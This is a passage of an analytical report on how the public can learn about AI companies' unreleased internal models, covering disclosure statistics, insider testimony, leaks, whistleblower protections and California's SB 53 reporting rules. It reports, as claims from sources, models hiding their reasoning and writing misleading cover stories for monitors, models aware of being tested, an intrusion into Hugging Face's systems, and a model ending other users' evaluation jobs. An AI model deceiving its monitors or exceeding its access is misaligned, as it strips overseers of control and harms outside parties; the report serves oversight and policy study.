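A week later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers covered about 9.3% of them. But the 372 include partial progress. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculated that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs.

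Even with this number, outsiders can't easily tell how good the model is. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both figures could be accurate, because a success rate depends on which problems are in the set. Leech and colleagues also count 90 of the solutions among the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. The model therefore solved at least 18% of those it attempted, so it seems to have done at least twice as well on the famous problems as on the whole set. That is odd if more famous problems tend to be harder, and an overall rate can't explain it.

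The information about method is uneven too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten. One of the most striking results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours, in which case the average, even if correct, does not describe one of the results readers are most likely to remember.

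OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted for its release of mathematical results, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus therefore went too far when he complained, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. He argues more convincingly that the release does not show how well the system works outside mathematics, where a computer often can't check the answer. Outsiders can learn only a little from an internal model's proofs about whether it could run a research programme.

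Some risks, though, are serious even when the success rate is low. Someone trying to break into a computer system can make thousands of attempts and may need only one to work. Regulators should therefore take successes seriously even when failures outnumber them ten to one.

OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, which suggests that an explicit public request can change what a developer publishes. The episode also looks a little like unravelling. OpenAI left out a number, people guessed it was very low, and in its next big release the company gave a number better than the guess. This fits the theory but can't confirm it, because the two releases covered different problems and OpenAI may have had other motives.

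### How to read silence

In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models, or the risks, unless it specifically says otherwise. At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on what they find. Applied more generally, Adler's rule is to assume that a company lacks any safeguard it doesn't mention.

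Whether this is a good guess depends on how many companies have the safeguard and how many of those don't mention it. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers have a safeguard and 10 of them don't mention it. The 50 developers without it are silent too, so 50 of the 60 silent developers lack the safeguard and Adler's rule is right 83% of the time. If 40 of those with the safeguard don't mention it, the rule is right for 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is hardly better than guessing. If the safeguard is so common that 90 developers have it, and 18 of them don't mention it, only 10 of the 28 silent developers lack it, so the rule is wrong more often than right.

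Charnock and colleagues discuss several reasons a developer with good practices might stay silent. Describing where models fit into the training process could give away a valuable method, and competitors could learn of a training run long before the product is released. Attackers or a misaligned model could use details of the safeguards to get around them. Testing is also expensive. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, but these tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably.

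These are much better reasons for withholding details than for saying nothing. A statement such as "We log all internal use and search the logs for signs of deception" takes almost no effort to write, and it gives competitors no method to copy and attackers little help. The share of traffic monitored is more sensitive, and the exact behaviour that triggers an alarm is more sensitive still. Adler's rule therefore works best for whether a safeguard exists and poorly for its details. Charnock and colleagues recommend general summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted outsiders bound by confidentiality. They suggest updating test results with every major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

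A company with a working safeguard usually has a motive to mention it, because every audience will see it as good news. Silence about capability is harder to interpret than silence about safeguards, since a developer might keep quiet because its internal model is disappointing or because it is strong enough to worry a regulator.

Companies may still avoid publishing even a short sentence about a safeguard, because others can later check their conduct against it. Charnock and colleagues see this as one of the benefits of disclosure, but a cautious lawyer would see it as a risk, particularly if the safeguard has gaps. That motive for silence is not wholly innocent, since it keeps others from discovering that the safeguard is weaker than the company would like to claim.

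METR's pilot in early 2026 partly tests the rule. All four companies in it had something to report about usage and monitoring that was not public, so a reader who took their silence to mean they had nothing more to disclose would have been wrong. This does not show that the monitoring was good enough, and it provides no information about companies that did not take part.

Adler's rule is easier to defend as a way to assign the burden of proof. A company can correct outsiders who wrongly assume that a safeguard is missing with a short statement and some evidence, but if they wrongly assume that it exists, nobody may check until something goes wrong. Adler compares AI companies to laboratories that study dangerous germs, where an internal failure can harm people outside, and few people would accept it if such a laboratory didn't disclose whether it monitors its air pressure.

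Developers can withdraw voluntary disclosures. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) acknowledged that developers published their safety frameworks voluntarily and argued for a law to prevent them from withdrawing the frameworks as models became more powerful. An omission deserves more suspicion when the company used to publish the missing figure. Trade secrets and the effort of writing rarely explain such a change, because they are much the same from one report to the next. Security might explain it if the models have become much better at exploiting what they read about their own safeguards, but the company can give that as its reason.

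## What staff say, and what leaks

Even if a company says nothing about its internal models, the public can learn about them from leaked documents and from its employees, thousands of whom know something. But this information can be incomplete or unreliable. Current employees say only what they can without losing their jobs. People who resign can say more, but they are usually arguing for a position. Anonymous sources can reveal secrets, but readers can't judge how the sources know them. A leaked document shows what someone inside the company wrote, which may not be true.

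### Staff who speak under their own names

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned publicly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, an unusually blunt statement for a current employee. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior people at AI developers were the most worried.

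Hubinger's 10% is the most striking part, but outsiders can learn little about internal models from it. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic because it covers only ten years. Still, the survey respondents gave numbers of this size without having seen any model from 2026.

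Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence. He would know if Anthropic had one, and the admission didn't help the company, which was about to sell shares to the public. About a week earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had written that alignment auditing (searching a model for hidden goals and bad behaviour) was "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques. Auditing is his own field, and outsiders can compare his statement with how much confidence Anthropic expresses in its later audits. But they can't learn from it which models were hard to audit or how much the audits missed.

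Current employees sometimes repeat what their employer has already said. In a November report for Axios, Mills supports the anonymous sources by citing a post by Anthropic's alignment lead, who warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The warning was a quotation from an essay by Amodei, the chief executive, so the post shows that a senior researcher agreed with him but adds no separate observation of a model.

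In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that worry is common among staff, but it doesn't show how many signers had seen an internal model do something alarming, since people may have signed because they found the general argument convincing.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, the colleague who had resigned, had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". The post had more than 115 million views within days.

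Coxon had a smaller financial stake than most people in his position. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. That makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong. It's also unclear which way equity would bias testimony, because talk of frighteningly powerful models can put investors off or convince them that the company is ahead.

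In the same interview, Coxon said that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them. This is a first-hand observation, and outside testers can look for the same behaviour in released models. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore about taking part in the race, not about Anthropic breaking a particular rule.

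People rarely volunteer facts that weaken their own case, so Coxon was probably being honest about this. Coxon's testimony is still weak evidence that Anthropic cut no corners. Although one witness can be enough to show that a company cut corners, someone who spent four months in one part of it can't rule out that this happened elsewhere.

Hubinger's reply also matched Coxon's claim less closely than it seemed to. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", then about four years away. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but gave a figure for the next ten years.

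David Robinson, who had left OpenAI by early October, was better placed to describe how a company decides what to disclose. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error and that AI companies needed layers of backup, like those in nuclear plants, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster.

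Most of the evidence Robinson gave, as the press relayed it, was already public, such as the intrusion by OpenAI's models into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He added that such mistakes were typical of how quickly and flexibly people at OpenAI worked. He was in a good position to judge that, but outsiders would need a record of near misses to test it. They would also learn more from an account of what OpenAI cut from those 12 safety reports than from a general verdict on its culture.

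OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had called off a launch of its Astra model that week after it failed the company's own safety tests. Critics can point out that OpenAI had built a model it could not make safe enough in time, while the company's defenders can point out that its tests stopped the launch.

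Many resignations reveal almost nothing about internal models. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter painfully short of specifics. Outsiders may not even learn why someone left. Tech Brew (2026) reported that two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells that same month, while Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. Counting departures is therefore a poor way to measure how dangerous the models are.

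Former staff have also made predictions that were wrong or impossible to check. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, said the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Without a date or a precise definition, nobody can tell whether he was right.

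In the same interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo more usefully described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Outsiders can't detect this kind of filtering from the finished publications, so they have to learn about it from people who have tried to publish there.

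### More than two dozen anonymous sources

On 24 November 2026, Mills published the broadest insider account so far, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all.

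The article's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release". That goes further than the article itself, in which some insiders think the problems can be fixed.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might hold back even when this was costly and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The lack of a denial is only weak support for the claims, because a company may leave an exaggeration uncorrected rather than discuss an unreleased model.

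The sources' claims about capability fit the public record. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. In September OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. These statements confirm that stronger models existed or were on the way, but not that they were "far" stronger. Anthropic described the step up to Model 2 as smaller than the one to Mythos Preview, although the sources may have been talking about newer models.

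There is less public evidence about control. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and the launch it called off around the start of October shows it had trouble meeting its own safety standards. But a model can be unfit for release without being uncontrollable. Unless a source names the model, the test and the number of attempts, "difficult to control" could mean that a model broke its rules in one run in ten or one in 10,000.

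One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick people. This is an argument about the future, and outsiders can assess it about as well as insiders can.

The number of sources is less impressive than it sounds if many of them learned about the problem in the same way. Imagine that 24 people each estimate how dangerous a model is. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the 24 estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

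24 ÷ (1 + 23ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the 24 people are equivalent to about seven independent observers. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to slightly fewer than two, and adding a thousand more like them would not raise the total above two. Nobody outside knows the right value for Mills's sources, but people who attend the same meetings and read the same test results can easily make the same mistakes. It helps that two companies are involved, each with its own models, but the benefit is smaller than it might be because staff move between the companies, as Coxon did, and follow each other's public arguments.

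Even with a shared origin, accounts from two dozen people who heard staff argue about whether to stop releasing models are very good evidence that the debate took place. They are much weaker evidence that the more worried side was right, especially if few of those people had tested the models themselves. Mills describes the group as familiar with the debates, and some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies.

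The people who talk to journalists may also be the most alarmed. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ thousands of people. If they employed 5,000 and only 2% thought the best internal models were unfit for release, that would still be 100 people, plenty for a report with two dozen sources. The July letter suggests that concern is more widespread than that, but its signatories came from more companies and endorsed a different claim.

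Staff have good reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). But anonymity hides what readers would most like to know about a source, such as their team, shareholdings and access to the model. A journalist can check these details privately, but readers have to trust that this happened.

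Anonymous claims are more credible when they contain details that could easily turn out to be wrong. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information relied on two people for a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff about plans for GPT 5.6. The sources said which day he spoke, that it was at a question-and-answer session, and that OpenAI planned a limited preview for a small group of partners. Other staff at the session could have contradicted them, and readers could soon compare the plan with the actual release.

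Outsiders can sometimes check only part of a claim. In April a single source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos and would release it only to a small set of companies, through an existing programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Outsiders can check whether that release happens, but they can't judge how similar the models are until someone tests both.

Sources could make claims about control easier to check by being specific. If someone said that a particular model had deceived its monitor in 30 out of 1,000 runs of a particular test, an outside evaluator would have something definite to ask for. The company would also find it harder to reply with a general statement about its commitment to safety.

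### Leaked documents and code

Documents can avoid some of these problems because readers can examine the original words. The draft announcement of Mythos Preview became public in March 2026, among close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had accidentally left accessible. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft called the model both "Mythos" and "Capybara". The draft described Capybara as a new tier, larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, then the top of Anthropic's range. It also warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

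On 31 March, days after the first leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update contained a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Developers copied it within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data.

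The leak exposed the software that connects the model to other tools and gives it instructions, along with some internal data on model performance, but not the model itself. The code also contained switches for dozens of features that appeared finished but that Anthropic had not released. One feature would let Claude keep working in the background while the user was idle. Another would let it review a session and carry what it learned into later conversations.

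Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, examined the code and found further signs that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara. He also made some guesses about the launch. The table compares the main claims from both leaks with what happened afterwards.

| Claim | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a new model called Mythos or Capybara | Draft announcement | Anthropic confirmed the model when asked and announced it 12 days later as Mythos Preview |
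| It is more capable than Opus | Draft announcement | Anthropic later reported an unusually large gain on its capability index |
| It poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks | Draft announcement | Anthropic kept it off general sale, mainly because of its hacking skills |
| It is larger than Opus | Draft announcement | Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models |
| Claude Code contains dozens of unreleased features | Source code | An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it |
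| Anthropic is about to launch the model | Paz's reading of the code | It did so a week later, but only for selected organisations |
| The model may come in a fast and a slow version | Paz's inference from the code | The two versions of its successor, released in June, differed in their safeguards |

The documents held up well, better than the guesses about Anthropic's plans, but most of the confirmation came from Anthropic itself. Its April announcement proved that the draft was genuine, and its decision to hold the model back showed that it took the hacking risk seriously. Neither was an independent measurement of that risk, so outsiders had to wait for people elsewhere to test the model.

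Leaked material can also be selective. Somebody at Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it was probably as slanted towards impressive news as a finished announcement. Programmers write source code to make a product work, so they have less reason to exaggerate. A switch in the code for a background assistant is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had built one, but it doesn't show whether staff were using it every day or had given up on it months before.

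The March leak also revealed much more about the model's existence and capabilities than about its internal use, which the public learned about mainly from the system card in April.

Most supposed leaks are far less reliable than these. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes a group of accounts on the social network X, one with 73,000 followers, that post clues about unreleased models. After an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, some users turned to numerology to guess when Astra would come out. Other accounts repeat such rumours, so the same clue can seem to come from many sources. To judge a rumour, a reader has to trace it to a file, a screenshot or a person with access, and many rumours can't be traced to any of these.

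## Whistleblower protection and its limits

The law gives some employees a safer way to report a danger than calling a journalist anonymously. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco notices that a new internal model can change the code that trains its successor, and that nobody has turned on the monitoring. Her legal protection depends on her job, how much harm she thinks the model could do, and whom she tells.

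### From a manager to the public

An employee who notices a problem will probably tell her manager first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for such a report or using a contract to prevent it. The law, as published on FindLaw, also protects reports to a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Her report can turn out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it.

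She may not be a covered employee, though. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the term means staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on the monitoring team would qualify, but an engineer who came across the problem while fixing something else might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

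An employer must give an employee who qualifies for whistleblower protection a way to report internally and anonymously. According to National Law Review, the company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and pass summaries to its officers and directors.

She can also go directly to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, on the same terms. But if she tells a journalist, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR, SB 53 doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect evaluation providers either.

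Employees who talk to evaluators as part of their job rely on their employer's permission rather than on whistleblower law, and the employer can later dispute what that permission covered.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. One argument for this view is that officials have powers to investigate and duties of confidentiality that a private group may lack. But a private evaluator may be better able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

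### Contracts, trade secrets and equity

Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement breaches it by passing on non-public information. If the information is commercially valuable, the company can also sue under trade-secret law. Since 2016, US federal law has given people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

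Non-disparagement agreements go further, because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong one. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, removed the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former staff from it. Confidentiality agreements remained, and staff who leave early still lose shares that have not vested, as Coxon did at Anthropic.

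In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risks, and to set up anonymous ways to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. SB 53 has since required an anonymous internal channel, but no US law gives AI employees a general right to go public.

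The letter contained little about the models themselves. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked on how few details the signatories offered. Outsiders couldn't tell from this lack of detail whether confidentiality agreements were silencing the signatories or whether they had general worries and no particular incident to report.

### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a developer can use an internal model recklessly without breaking any law. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, given in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in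 damage.

The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a purely internal model counts. The threshold for harm is harder to meet. When an early version of Mythos Preview ended other users' evaluation jobs, the damage was far less than $1 billion. The engineer in San Francisco would have to explain how an unmonitored model with access to training code could lead to a catastrophe. She might be able to, but she would risk losing her job if a lawyer disagreed.

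She can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, without having to show any danger. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If her employer promised in its framework to monitor all internal use but doesn't, she can report that. If it promised only "appropriate measures", she has much less to point to. A vague promise therefore protects the company from outsiders, who can't check it, and from employees, who can't easily report a breach.

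For the same reason, whistleblower groups have opposed any deal that would give up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they argued that protection is worth much less when there are no AI laws whose violation employees can report.

### The federal bill and the European rules

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect covered individuals who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger falls short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard the bill's most important feature. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

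Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and requires only that they act in good faith. AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of public view. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could still leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. A California employee who reported a breach of the state's SB 53 might therefore have to rely on that law alone for protection.

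In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues published their analysis. The stand-alone bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Until Congress acts, securities law offers a partial substitute. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act if a company breaks securities law, for example in how it markets its technology to investors. This could matter more as developers sell shares to the public. Under securities law, an employee could report a company for lying to investors about its monitoring, but not for lacking monitoring it had never claimed to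 have.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, and the Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. Reports can also concern conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, partly because lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to models that a company only uses itself. The directive also works through the national laws of member states, so it more clearly helps staff in the EU than staff in the United States.

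The directive sometimes protects people who go public, which neither American text does. It protects them if they first told the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

| Who the employee tells | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager with authority to act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
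| A regulator | Yes | Yes, and Congress | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Not normally |
| A journalist or the public | No | No | Under certain conditions |

Whistleblower protection applies only if the employee and the danger both qualify. Even then, the employee may struggle to prove why she was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

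### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

An article in The Information on 1 September reportedly prompted the inquiry. It described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI looked for the article's source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin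 (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the team found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that also took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says that the three safety team members it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. It has not published what they shared or with whom. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company or leaking to The Information. They published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter and the reasons each of them says OpenAI gave.

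Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says it was because she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

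These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

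Neither side has given outsiders enough to decide who is right. OpenAI could have good legal reasons not to publish details about former staff, and using disappearing messages to discuss work with an outsider would worry many employers. The messages may also have disappeared before anyone could check them. But a company with a strong case could have given each former employee a written reason in private, and Korbak says he got none.

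SB 53 probably would not have helped the three researchers even if their account is entirely correct. The law protects disclosures only to certain people, and METR and Greenblatt are not among them. A design that hides a model's reasoning also does not clearly count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Moreover, the researchers don't claim to have disclosed confidential information as whistleblowers. They say they followed the rules while working with outsiders, a situation whistleblower law was not written to cover.

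They warned in their letter that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside assessors and keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring. Nobody has measured how much this fear keeps staff from speaking, but a simple calculation shows where it would matter most.

If 20 people know about a problem and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If fear halves each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 64%. If only five people know, it falls from 41% to 23%. Problems with a new model that only a small testing group can use would therefore be especially likely to stay secret. The real effect of fear could be larger, because seeing the same colleague dismissed may deter everyone from reporting.

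### What whistleblowing has revealed

In the clearest example so far, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October, and they took it from The New York Times.

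The public heard about the warnings only after the breach. Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter, had written to OpenAI before, but the lawmakers said the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. They have since asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked him to explain what the three researchers shared and why that was grounds for dismissal.

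OpenAI has provided some support for the two employees' concern. On the day of the letter, it announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This makes it more plausible that better monitoring would have caught the problem in time, although the original team might not have done as well, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for. The replay doesn't show how many other tests ran without proper monitoring, or for how long.

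Earlier cases revealed less about internal use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had previously received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the memo was about protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and research secrets from spies. It was not about what staff were doing with the models.

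Reports to officials may contain more, but the public can't read them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that California will publish an anonymised summary of employee reports each year, starting in 2027. If the first summary covers few reports, readers won't know whether staff had little to report, didn't qualify for protection or were afraid to use it.

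## What the law makes developers report

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and European Union rules may also cover internal use. A company can stop publishing voluntary risk reports whenever it likes, but it must keep sending the ones required by law. Nearly all of the required reports go to officials, and the public has no right to read most of them.

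### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) imposes its main duties only on large frontier developers. These are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Each developer covered by the law must publish and follow a framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company handles risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe the company's approach to reviewing its safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". A general description of the procedure would probably meet this requirement, which is weaker than the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests when it summarises it as a duty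 to explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate.

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. The law doesn't require it to include the models' names, test results or number of users. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. California may or may not have known about Anthropic's Model 2 before the company disclosed it in August.

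The public can't find out, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to do the same for the summaries. According to the California State Assembly (2025), late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have to file these reports.

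Even a quarterly summary can miss the whole period between a model's first internal use and its announcement. Mythos Preview was in wide use among Anthropic's staff for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports are due every 91 days and the dates fall at random, the chance that one falls within a given 42 days is 42 ÷ 91, or 46%. If a company decided that reporting every six months was reasonable, the chance would be 23%.

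Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and California's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition is narrow, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would not count if nobody was hurt. Neither would the episode in which Mythos Preview ended other users' evaluation jobs.

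The remaining kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The misleading "cover stories" that Mills's anonymous sources described might qualify, but the company would first judge whether they did.

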